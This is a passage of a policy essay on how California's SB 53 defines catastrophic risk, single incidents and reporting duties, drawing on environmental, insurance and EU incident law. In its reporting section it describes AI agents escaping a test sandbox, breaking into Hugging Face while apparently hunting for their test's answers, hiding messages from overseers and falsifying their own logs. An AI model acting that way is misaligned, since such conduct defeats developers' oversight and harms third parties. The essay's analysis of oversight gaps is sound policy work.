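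The rule attracted heavy criticism, and CEQ replaced it in 1986. Critics had pointed out that one can "always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding another misfortune. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told CEQ that nobody knew how to do a worst-case analysis. The new rule required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis was based on credible evidence and not on pure conjecture.

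The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service was unsure how the resort would affect a herd of mule deer, and an appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously held that NEPA had never required such an analysis and that CEQ had good reason to drop its own rule requiring one, because that rule gave too much weight to highly speculative harms.

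The Court also wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to be lost, because NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". SB 53 is similar in this respect.

About five weeks before the decision, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. The law-journal article *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony. But the spill is weak evidence against the 1986 rule, because tankers had run aground before and an agency could have found credible evidence that it would happen again. The rule is less suited to unprecedented disasters, including some of the harms people fear from frontier AI, because there may be little evidence for them until they happen.

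The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) no longer has a rule on the subject. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all its NEPA regulations from 11 April 2025, and a final rule with the same title confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, CEQ concluded that it lacked authority to bind other agencies, which now follow their own procedures. The reason was unrelated to unlikely disasters. NEPA itself still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

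### What "foreseeable and material" might require

SB 53 defines neither word, so a court might well look to other laws. "Foreseeable" resembles the wording of the 1986 rule. If a court read it the same way, the word would exclude the petrol tanker in the tunnel but include an unlikely disaster if there was credible evidence for it. A developer's own tests could supply that evidence. If a company's evaluators had seen a model plan a workable attack on a city's water supply, the company could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable.

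"Material" is the word more likely to set a minimum probability. A court could require the same minimum for every harm above the severity threshold, or it could accept a lower probability for a larger harm. American securities law does the second. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks are material to investors depends on both the probability of the merger and its importance to the company. If a court read "material" the same way here, a 0.1% chance of a thousand deaths might be material even if a 0.1% chance of fifty-one deaths was not.

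This would bring something like expected harm into the definition, but only above the threshold, so the definition would still exclude the forty-death risk. The comparison with securities law is also imperfect, because that law's test is based on what a reasonable investor would want to know, whereas SB 53 doesn't specify whose view of the risk counts.

The British criterion is one example of what a numeric limit on likelihood might look like. In the earlier example, two companies each had a model with a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills hundreds of people. If the 1% is a yearly figure, each model's risk is 50 times the British limit for 50 or more deaths. HSE would call that risk intolerable at a chemical plant. Under SB 53 it would very probably be material, but not forbidden.

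SB 53 also does not specify the period over which to measure the probability, or whether to add separate risks together. A model may have a small chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month and a much larger one over three years. A developer facing a hundred separate risks, each with a 0.01% yearly chance of mass deaths, has a total yearly chance of about 1%, but it might judge each risk too small to be material and disclose none of them. Aircraft regulators avoid this problem by setting a tolerable total and dividing it among the possible failures.

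A regulator could close these gaps without choosing a precise probability. It could specify that the probability covers a model's whole period of use and that developers must combine risks from the same model. How sure officials must be before they act is a separate question, and it is harder to answer when the action is to stop a model.

### $67.9 billion a year from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues attempted the arithmetic that the laws leave out, converting what a model can do into expected harm. For each kind of attack *j*, they calculate

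*E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ*

where *Nⱼ* is the number of attempts a year, *Pⱼ* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *hⱼ* the average harm from a success. Their main example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

They assume that large companies would face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI. They then suppose that the model increases attempts by 10%, that 60% of the added attempts succeed, as in the simulation, and that each success costs $4 million. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The total across ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary online service.

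Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion in SB 53. To bring the expected harm down to $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. Under their assumptions, the expected harm would be $39.3 billion a year with safety filters, $0.32 billion with a service restricted to vetted customers, and $135.8 billion if the model were published for anyone to download. They treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check and do not suggest that any existing system achieves it. This target is probably the most useful result, because auditors can measure how often banned users get through a company's checks but cannot measure a future catastrophe.

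The dollar total is much less useful for applying SB 53. Anterola and colleagues warn that it is a yearly total over many attacks, whereas the Act's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. About $49.7 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms, with assumed losses of $10,000 to $550,000 per successful attack, far below the threshold. Much of the harm might also not meet the Act's condition that a model carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

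The $1 billion benchmark also distinguishes poorly between models. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed capability threshold on the attack simulation and say the threshold does not depend on the dollar figures.

The same assumptions also give a rough exceedance probability, which is closer to what the statute requires. The average successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten kinds of attack: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and a compromise of strategic national importance, at $10 billion. For these two kinds, multiplying the added attempts by their chance of success gives about 0.0026 additional successes a year, or one in roughly 380 years. The calculation for SB 53 therefore depends almost entirely on attacks that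 contribute less than $10 million a year to the total expected harm of $67.9 billion.

Even that estimate is unreliable, because the model contains only average losses. An analyst also needs to know how widely losses vary to estimate how often they cross a threshold. For example, attacks through a software supplier cost $500 million on average, and the assumptions imply 0.35 additional successful attacks a year. If one in ten of these cost more than twice the average, they alone would cause a loss above $1 billion about every 29 years. Some of the illustrative inputs also look doubtful. The same table implies that, even without any help from AI, there would be about seven attacks a year that each cost at least $3 billion.

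The estimate also leaves out defensive use of the same models. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defences stopped all the added harm from the simpler attacks, about $18 billion of added harm a year would remain. That supports their conclusion that public access leads to more than $1 billion of added harm a year, but it doesn't show that any single attack would cross the statutory threshold.

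### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

For biological weapons, the severity threshold is rarely in doubt, but the likelihood is unknown. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, but don't put numbers in it. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there is no useful record of how many people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against experience.

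Anterola and colleagues break an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If every stage had a 50% chance, the whole attack would succeed about 1.6% of the time. A model that made the planning stage certain to succeed would only double that to 3.1%, because the practical stages would remain as hard as before. The multiplication can understate the danger when an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, because the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route. They add that automated laboratories and specialised biological software are weakening some of the practical barriers.

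Experiments have measured only parts of this process. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the research institute RAND, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without the language models of the time. In later trials by Anthropic, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the company's preset warning level of 2. The company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and Anterola and colleagues caution that these differences may be noise. Even a reliable doubling of the scores would not show how likely an attack is.

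The older regimes can proceed without that number. When the likelihood is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on its consequences. Without limits, this approach would bring back scenarios like the petrol tanker in the tunnel. The 1986 environmental rule set a limit by requiring credible evidence for a scenario, but no estimate of its frequency. A regulator could interpret "material" the same way. If tests showed that a model gave real help with a difficult stage of making a weapon, and experts agreed that people could complete the remaining stages, the developer would have to treat the risk as material even if nobody knew whether its yearly probability was one in a hundred or one in a million.

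## What counts as one incident, and who caused it

A threshold on total harm needs a rule for which harms to add together. Without one, nobody could say whether two explosions that each killed thirty people crossed California's casualty threshold. Insurers and financial regulators already have such rules, because payments and reporting duties depend on which harms are counted together.

### Grouping losses by time or by cause

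Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, against disasters that cause many claims at once. The reinsurer often pays only for losses above a fixed sum from one event, so the contract has to define an event. Many contracts do this partly with an *hours clause*, which counts only losses that occur within a set number of consecutive hours. The Singapore Reinsurers' Association's *Hours Clause* says the limit is usually 72 or 168 hours.

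Suppose a storm costs an insurer £4 million a day in claims for five days, and its reinsurer covers losses above £10 million. If all five days count as one event, the claims total £20 million and the reinsurer owes £10 million. Under a 72-hour clause, only three days' claims can be added together, so the reinsurer owes £2 million.

Parties can dispute even a clause like this, which looks mechanical. The British insurer Covéa covered children's nurseries, which had to close on 20 March 2020 because of Covid-19 and stayed closed until July. Its reinsurance covered losses above £10 million from "one catastrophe". 4 Pump Court's *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) explains that the contract set periods of 72 to 504 hours for named dangers such as hurricanes and floods, and 168 hours for anything else. The reinsurer argued that a pandemic was not a catastrophe, and that in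 any case only the first 168 hours of lost income counted.

The Court of Appeal in London rejected both arguments in 2024. It held that each nursery's loss occurred when the closure took effect, so all the income lost over the following months counted as falling within the 168 hours. According to HFW's *Reinsurance "catastrophes" and "hours clauses"*, the trial judge had decided what counts as a single catastrophe by looking for a coherent and identifiable happening that had a rough beginning and end and made matters significantly worse.

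The European rules for computer failures at financial firms, part of a regime known as DORA, group incidents by cause as well as time. The European Commission requires a firm to treat several smaller incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the reporting criteria. For example, a faulty update might interrupt a bank's payment service in March and again in May, each time affecting 6% of the service's clients and costing €60,000. Each failure is below the thresholds of 10% of clients and €100,000, but if they affected different clients, they pass both thresholds together and the bank has to report them.

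The Commission made the rule because repeated failures with one cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) has the same six-month rule for companies outside finance.

### Two aircraft and $3.5 billion

Events can be hard to count even when nobody disputes what happened, as the World Trade Center litigation shows. Silverstein Properties leased the site in July 2001 and insured it with about two dozen companies for roughly $3.5 billion "per occurrence". On 11 September, two hijacked aircraft hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. The loss far exceeded $3.5 billion, so Silverstein could recover up to that amount if the attack was one occurrence and up to $7 billion if it was two.

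Only one insurer had issued a final policy by then, so the courts had to work out which draft terms bound each of the others. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a federal appeals court held that three insurers had agreed to a form written by Silverstein's broker. That form defined all losses from "one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, and the court found that two crashes under a single plan plainly fit that definition.

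Another insurer, Travelers, had used a form that did not define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that New York law already fixed the word's meaning as the direct physical cause of the damage, so two aircraft would be two occurrences. The court disagreed and left the question to a jury.

Earlier cases had not produced a general rule either. In one, two walls collapsed fifty minutes apart in the same heavy rain, and New York's highest court counted two accidents. The builders' policy covered their liability to other people, so the court looked at their negligence in building each wall rather than at the rain. In another, snow brought down two parts of a roof several days apart, and a jury found two occurrences under the owner's property insurance. The judge had told the jurors to decide whether the collapses were one continuous event or separate, causally unrelated events.

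Two juries counted the World Trade Center attacks differently for different insurers. In spring 2004, a jury found that nearly half of the insurers owed for only one occurrence, according to Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts* (2006). That December, a second jury found two occurrences under the terms that bound nine others. *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005) puts the added value of that finding to Silverstein at up to $1.1 billion. The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, and Claims Journal (2006) quotes the court's explanation that the forms "were designed with different interests in mind".

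The most Silverstein could collect was $4.68 billion. Claims Journal (2007) reported that insurers had paid about half of that by May 2007, when seven of them settled the rest of the dispute for $2 billion. The litigation had lasted almost six years.

Silverstein wanted two occurrences because its figure was a maximum payment for each. Covéa's losses had to exceed a minimum, so it wanted them counted as one. The AI laws also set a minimum, so a developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to split what a regulator would see as one large incident into many small ones.

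### "A single incident" in three cases

SB 53 requires the harm to arise from "a single incident" but doesn't define the phrase. The New York and Illinois laws repeat it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two, although Illinois adds fraud to the list of crimes. Similarly, the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident".

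The Californian wording suggests counting what the model did rather than how many times people were hurt. The incident must involve a frontier model "doing" one of the listed things, and the harm only has to arise from that incident. If a model helped a group make a pathogen and the group released it in three cities, all the deaths could arise from one incident of assistance. If a model escaped its developer's control and then attacked fifty companies, the escape could be the single incident.

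The phrase matters most for harms that have the same total but a different pattern.

| Case | Under SB 53 as written | With a rule combining incidents that share a root cause |
|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack causes $1.2 billion of damage | Covered, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | No change |
| 300 attacks cause $4 million each through the same weakness in a model | Arguable if one group ran them all, probably not covered if 300 unrelated criminals did | Covered on the same condition about oversight, if they fall within the set period |
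| A chatbot slowly causes psychological harm to many users | Not covered | No change |

The single attack is the easiest case. It could spread through thousands of companies and still be one incident, because the model carried out one attack. The remaining disputes would be about how much of the $1.2 billion was property damage rather than, say, lost trade.

The 300 attacks also cost $1.2 billion. Suppose the weakness is a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards. If one gang used it to make the model attack 300 companies under a single plan, the campaign would resemble the two hijackings, and a court could reasonably call it one incident. If 300 criminals who had never met each found the phrasing on an internet forum, their attacks would have only the weakness in common. The broker's wording, "one series of similar causes", might be broad enough to cover those attacks,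 but "a single incident" is narrower, and a court applying it would probably count 300 incidents.

Investigators could find out afterwards who had run the attacks. A developer assessing the weakness before release has no attackers to trace, and could place the risk below the threshold by assuming that all attackers would act separately. That assumption would be hard to defend, because one organised gang could exploit the same weakness as 300 separate criminals.

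Psychological harm falls outside the definition for two reasons. It builds up over many conversations, with no single event that could count as the incident. It also doesn't match any of the listed routes, since a model that worsens a user's delusions is not helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or, in most cases, evading anyone's control. Its conduct is also unlikely to amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Gomez and colleagues, who criticise SB 53 for having no rule for combining incidents, call this kind of harm a "standing condition". Such a rule would not bring psychological harm within SB 53 unless legislators also added a route.

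### What the model contributed

The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. After an attack, investigators can read the attackers' conversations with the model, examine the tools they used and check whether the attackers had already found the method elsewhere. Before an attack, the developer has no such conversations to read, so it has to estimate how much harder the act would be without the model for a particular kind of person with particular resources.

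The answer depends heavily on that person's expertise. A trained virologist may gain almost nothing from advice that saves a beginner months of failed experiments. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the expert report commissioned by California's governor, which found growing evidence that models contribute to weapons risks "for novices". Evaluators therefore compare how beginners perform with and without the model's help.

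If *p₁* is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help and *p₀* the chance without it, the model adds *p₁ − p₀*. As a share of the successes that occur with the model's help, its contribution is

*(p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

Suppose 10,000 criminals a year attempt the same kind of attack, all with the model's help, and 3% succeed. Without the model, 2% would have. The model therefore caused 100 of the 300 successful attacks, but there may be no way to tell which 100. If each of the 300 victims sued separately with no better evidence than these rates, each could show only a one-in-three chance that the model had made the difference. Civil courts usually require a victim to show that it probably did, so all 300 could lose.

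A developer that assesses the scenario in advance doesn't have this problem, because it can say that the model adds a hundred successful attacks a year without saying who the victims will be. In this respect, causation is easier to judge before the event than after it, if someone can measure the two success rates. The same is true of psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could say whether the harm in an individual conversation would have happened without the AI, but a comparison of large groups of users might still show an effect.

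SB 53 leaves open whether to count all the harm from an attack or only the harm a model added. Suppose a group could have killed forty people with a crude nerve agent it made on its own, but a model's advice improves the weapon and it kills sixty. The twenty added deaths are below the threshold, but the full sixty are above it. Counting all sixty fits the statute's words better, since someone can contribute to a death that would have happened anyway. Counting only the added deaths would exclude a model that made a bad attack considerably worse.

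The definition also uses "material" twice, as separate tests of how likely the attack is and how much the model contributes to it. A model that only drafted the ransom note might be involved in a very likely attack, but its contribution to the damage would be trivial. A model that designed a weapon might contribute a great deal to a very unlikely attack.

### Information from other sources

SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form outside foundation models, such as a recipe in a library book. The exclusion probably does not apply to much of the advice a capable model can give, because that advice is not available elsewhere in a similar form, even if every underlying fact is public. For example, a model might combine steps from forty papers, reject the methods that do not work and explain to a beginner why the last batch failed. The exclusion is even less relevant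 when a model breaks into a network by itself, because the damage comes from the model's actions rather than from information it gives someone.

Rival models also make it harder to judge what a model contributed. If two companies sell models that give the same dangerous help, each could argue that an attacker would have used the other's model, so its own made no difference. By that reasoning neither model contributed, even though the attack would have failed if neither had existed. Legislators blocked this argument for information by excluding only information available from a source other than a foundation model. They did not expressly block it for other kinds of help, but a court could infer from the exclusion that it should ask what would have happened if no foundation model had existed.

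If a user posts a model's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The developer could then exclude that information when it assesses its next model, even though the information came from its earlier model.

### Whether to add related incidents together

The single-incident limit prevents many ordinary crimes from being counted together as a catastrophe. A model that defrauded 250,000 people of $5,000 each would cause $1.25 billion of losses. Those frauds would be serious, but police, banks and courts deal with $5,000 losses every day, and the developer could afford to pay for them. Without the limit, the total would also depend heavily on how many people used the model, so a popular model with a slight weakness could exceed the threshold while a far more dangerous one with few users stayed below it. If developers had to add up the losses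 from all the small cyberattacks in Anterola and colleagues' estimate, the total for nearly every capable model would exceed $1 billion.

The limit is also fairly easy to administer. An official can usually recognise one large attack, whereas adding up small ones requires someone to collect reports from hundreds of victims and show that the attacks had the same cause.

But a weakness in a model is present in every copy of it, so criminals can exploit it in hundreds of places before anyone notices. Each of the 300 companies sees only its own $4 million loss, and the developer may be the only one able to see the pattern. One repair could also prevent all the later attacks, so it makes sense to regulate the weakness as a single risk. These reasons don't apply to 300 unrelated crimes that happen to involve the same model.

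A rule modelled on DORA could count incidents within six months as one if they shared a root cause. It would need adapting because a bank counts failures in its own systems, whereas a developer would have to count losses at other companies, which may not tell it about them. Legislators would also have to say how specific a root cause must be. Almost every attack would count together if the cause could be "the model is good at hacking", but only those that one repair could have stopped would do so if it had to be as specific as "this wording gets past the safeguards". The narrower definition keeps most of the advantage of the single-incident limit, since the 250,000 frauds would count together only if they all depended on the same weakness.

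Such a rule would probably make forecasting easier too. A developer can estimate the total damage from a known weakness using how often criminals will exploit it, how much each attack will cost and how long the repair will take, whereas predicting a single billion-dollar attack means imagining a rare event. At fifty attacks a month and $4 million each, a weakness would cause $1.2 billion of damage over six months, but less than $50 million if the developer found and repaired it within a week. A developer with good monitoring could therefore show that the risk was below the threshold. One that had published its model for anyone to download could not repair the copies, and would have to assume that the attacks continued for the whole six months.

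## Reporting duties and the events that fall below the line

A developer can repair a weakness within a week only if somebody notices the first attacks and connects them. One purpose of a reporting duty is to collect these early signs so that officials and companies can prevent something worse. Another purpose, alerting emergency services to a disaster, calls for a different threshold.

Emergency crews have little time to spare, so a duty to alert them should cover only serious events. A reporting duty meant to collect warnings has to cover much smaller events, because small failures are far more common than disasters. Suppose one in every 1,000 escapes by an AI model from its test environment ends in catastrophe. After 300 escapes, there is a 74% chance that none has ended in catastrophe. In that case, a state that required reports only of catastrophes would have received none, and would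 have missed 300 cases it could have learned from.

SB 53 has both purposes. According to the legislature's findings, prompt reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and help them respond. An incident in July 2026 tested how well the Act's definitions serve those aims.

### The Hugging Face break-in

During an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's later account that about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked for roughly two and a half days. They were apparently looking for the answers to their own test. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached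 five customer datasets. The published accounts mention no injuries.

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The San Francisco news site Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

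SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in clearly does not fit three of them. One of the three covers unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The accounts of July do not mention anyone taking weights. Even if thieves copied a company's most dangerous model, this clause would not require the company to tell the state until someone had been injured or killed.

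Another covers loss of control of a frontier model, but only one "causing death or bodily injury". According to the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added this injury condition. Without it, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the break-in, because it plainly lost control of its models.

The catastrophe clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply. The models' conduct was on the Act's list, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack. But nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

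### The clause that needs no injury

The remaining clause is the only one that applies before anyone has suffered harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

The Act excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reported that the Act expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Mission Local reports that METR, a research organisation that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. So there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI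 had to report the break-in. Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, and his office may not have known about the falsified logs.

OpenAI could answer that models cheating on a test do not demonstrate a greater risk of mass casualties. This answer would be stronger if the models had stayed inside the company. By attacking another company on their own, they showed that they could do two of the things the Act lists as routes to catastrophe. Still, the phrase leaves a developer considerable room to decide that an incident doesn't qualify. It also makes the severity figure relevant even to the clause that requires no harm, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above that figure.

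The definition also limits emergency alerts, because the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers applies only to incidents that already meet it. If a model escaped and began interfering with a hospital's equipment, the loss-of-control clause would not apply until a patient was hurt. Unless the model had also deceived its developer, the Act would not require the company to raise the alarm before then. The company would very likely call the hospital anyway, but an alerting rule should not depend on companies giving warnings voluntarily.

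### Proposals to change the definition

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the reports are exempt from public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, told KQED in July that it was still "meaningful and impactful" and that his work on the subject was unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. Those included cases where a model acted on its own without a user asking it to. Wiener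 won a seat in Congress in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

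SB 53's reporting form already asks whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and the definition is not limited to models on sale, so the timing of an incident was not the main obstacle in July. The more important change in OpenAI's proposal is that the reporting trigger would depend on what the model did, with no minimum number of injuries. However, the proposal's limit to third parties would leave out some useful warnings. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to a public code-sharing website. As far as KQED reports, that model had not compromised anyone's confidential information, but its escape was a warning of the same kind.

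Another objection came from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that monitoring throughout development would cost smaller rivals more than they could easily absorb, and could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost is a fair concern about continuous monitoring, which legislators could limit to large developers, as they did with several of SB 53's other duties. It is a weak objection to reporting an escape that a company has already discovered, since a short report costs little to write.

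California does not appear to have amended the definition since. On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the state's unfinished tasks.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The missing report probably made little practical difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible and, according to KQED, said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. More information is probably lost about incidents that companies have not announced.

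On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and no court has tested the claim yet. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the complaint's claim that a lack of transparency has kept the true extent of the danger unknown. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

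State officials had to ask for this information through general investigative powers. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states on 3 August, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month. California sent its own subpoena on 30 September. Such investigations usually start after a company has had a public failure, so they are a poor way to learn about small failures at companies that haven't had one.

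Large developers send the state summaries of the risk from internal use, but these do not fill this gap. They contain the company's judgment of the risk, and the Act does not require them to describe the incidents that judgment is based on.

### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, as they stood in April 2026, developers mostly don't have to report an incident unless it has caused harm. To see what a different set of rules would catch, they wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real incidents.

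An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the rules' scope. Three kinds of event then require immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and the developer's loss of control over the AI. For any other incident, the assessor checks whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones and rates the severity of the harm on a five-level scale. The assessor also checks whether the incident could spread across borders, whether cross-border damage would be irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

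| Result | Incidents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed cyber-espionage using Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian-linked influence operations | The espionage met an immediate trigger; the others qualified once related cases were grouped |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Limited harm, but a sign of wider risk |
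| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No confirmed AI role; military use; AI did not cause the harm |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which the AI's role was clear. A near-miss rule can cover incidents like the exposed database, which a rule that counted only actual harm would have treated as minor. Security researchers got into the database and found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, but thought it could have reached level 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first.

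The results for deepfakes and psychological harm are less convincing. An incident with no immediate trigger needed level 4 harm to qualify for escalation, but neither scored above level 3 in any category. Gomez and colleagues escalated both by judging the combined effect of many cases, so the outcome depended on the assessor's judgment. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results.

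The test also can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce, because all ten incidents were notable enough to be recorded and studied. A fair test of false alarms would also need to include many ordinary faults. The test is better evidence of what current laws miss than of how well the proposed replacement would work.

They attribute the missed incidents to four patterns in how the laws are written. The first is that the laws require confirmed harm before a report is due, even for dangers that officials need to hear about sooner. The only exception they identify in the Californian law, SB 53, is its deception clause. They describe the law's clause on model weights as covering thefts that cause property damage as well as injury, but that wording comes from the whistleblower chapter. The duty to report a theft to the state applies only if it causes death or bodily injury.

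Harm spread over many cases can also stay below a threshold when each incident is assessed alone. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but each image by itself might rate only level 2 or 3.

Some thresholds are also hard to apply. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer must first work out which laws these are and what an infringement would look like in its data. SB 53's casualty and damage figures are much clearer, though they leave out moderate harm.

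The last pattern is treating every harm as an event with a start and an end. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A duty to report whenever such harm exists would always apply, and officials would learn nothing new from the reports.

### Diseases that countries must always notify

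Public health law already requires reports of some events regardless of the number of victims. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among members of the World Health Organization, countries must notify the organisation of any case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For less clear events, officials answer four questions, such as whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad, and notify if at least two answers are yes.

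A minimum case count would make little sense for these diseases. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a single case would mean that something had gone badly wrong, and an outbreak could grow faster than officials could count it. The list is workable because it is short and a laboratory can confirm which disease a patient has.

Gomez and colleagues based their three immediate triggers on this list. They argue that such triggers are justified when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single party can see both the danger and the harm. The July break-in illustrates the last condition. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI, which had the records that explained it, connected it to its own tests.

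SB 53 already names two of the three triggers, weight theft and loss of control, but adds an injury condition to each. Legislators could turn both clauses into always-notify rules by deleting that condition. They would then need to define "loss of control", which the Act does not do. There is no laboratory test for it, and the term arguably covers a coding assistant that deletes the wrong folder. A workable definition might cover a model that gets past a security boundary or reaches a system its developer had not authorised it to use. That would include both escapes OpenAI disclosed in July and exclude the deleted folder.

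### Near misses and tolerance limits

A mistake by a pilot or controller that brings two airliners too close together may injure nobody, but the same mistake could cause a collision next time. International aviation rules therefore provide for investigating serious near misses as well as crashes, to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. In the United States, pilots and controllers can also send confidential reports to a NASA programme, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

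Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that required near-miss reports, and the European Union's chemical-safety directive only encourages them. Near-miss reports can reveal dangerous events that legislators did not think to put on an always-notify list. But near misses are harder to define than listed events, so a legal duty to report every one would be hard to enforce. A voluntary system alongside a short compulsory list would avoid much of that difficulty.

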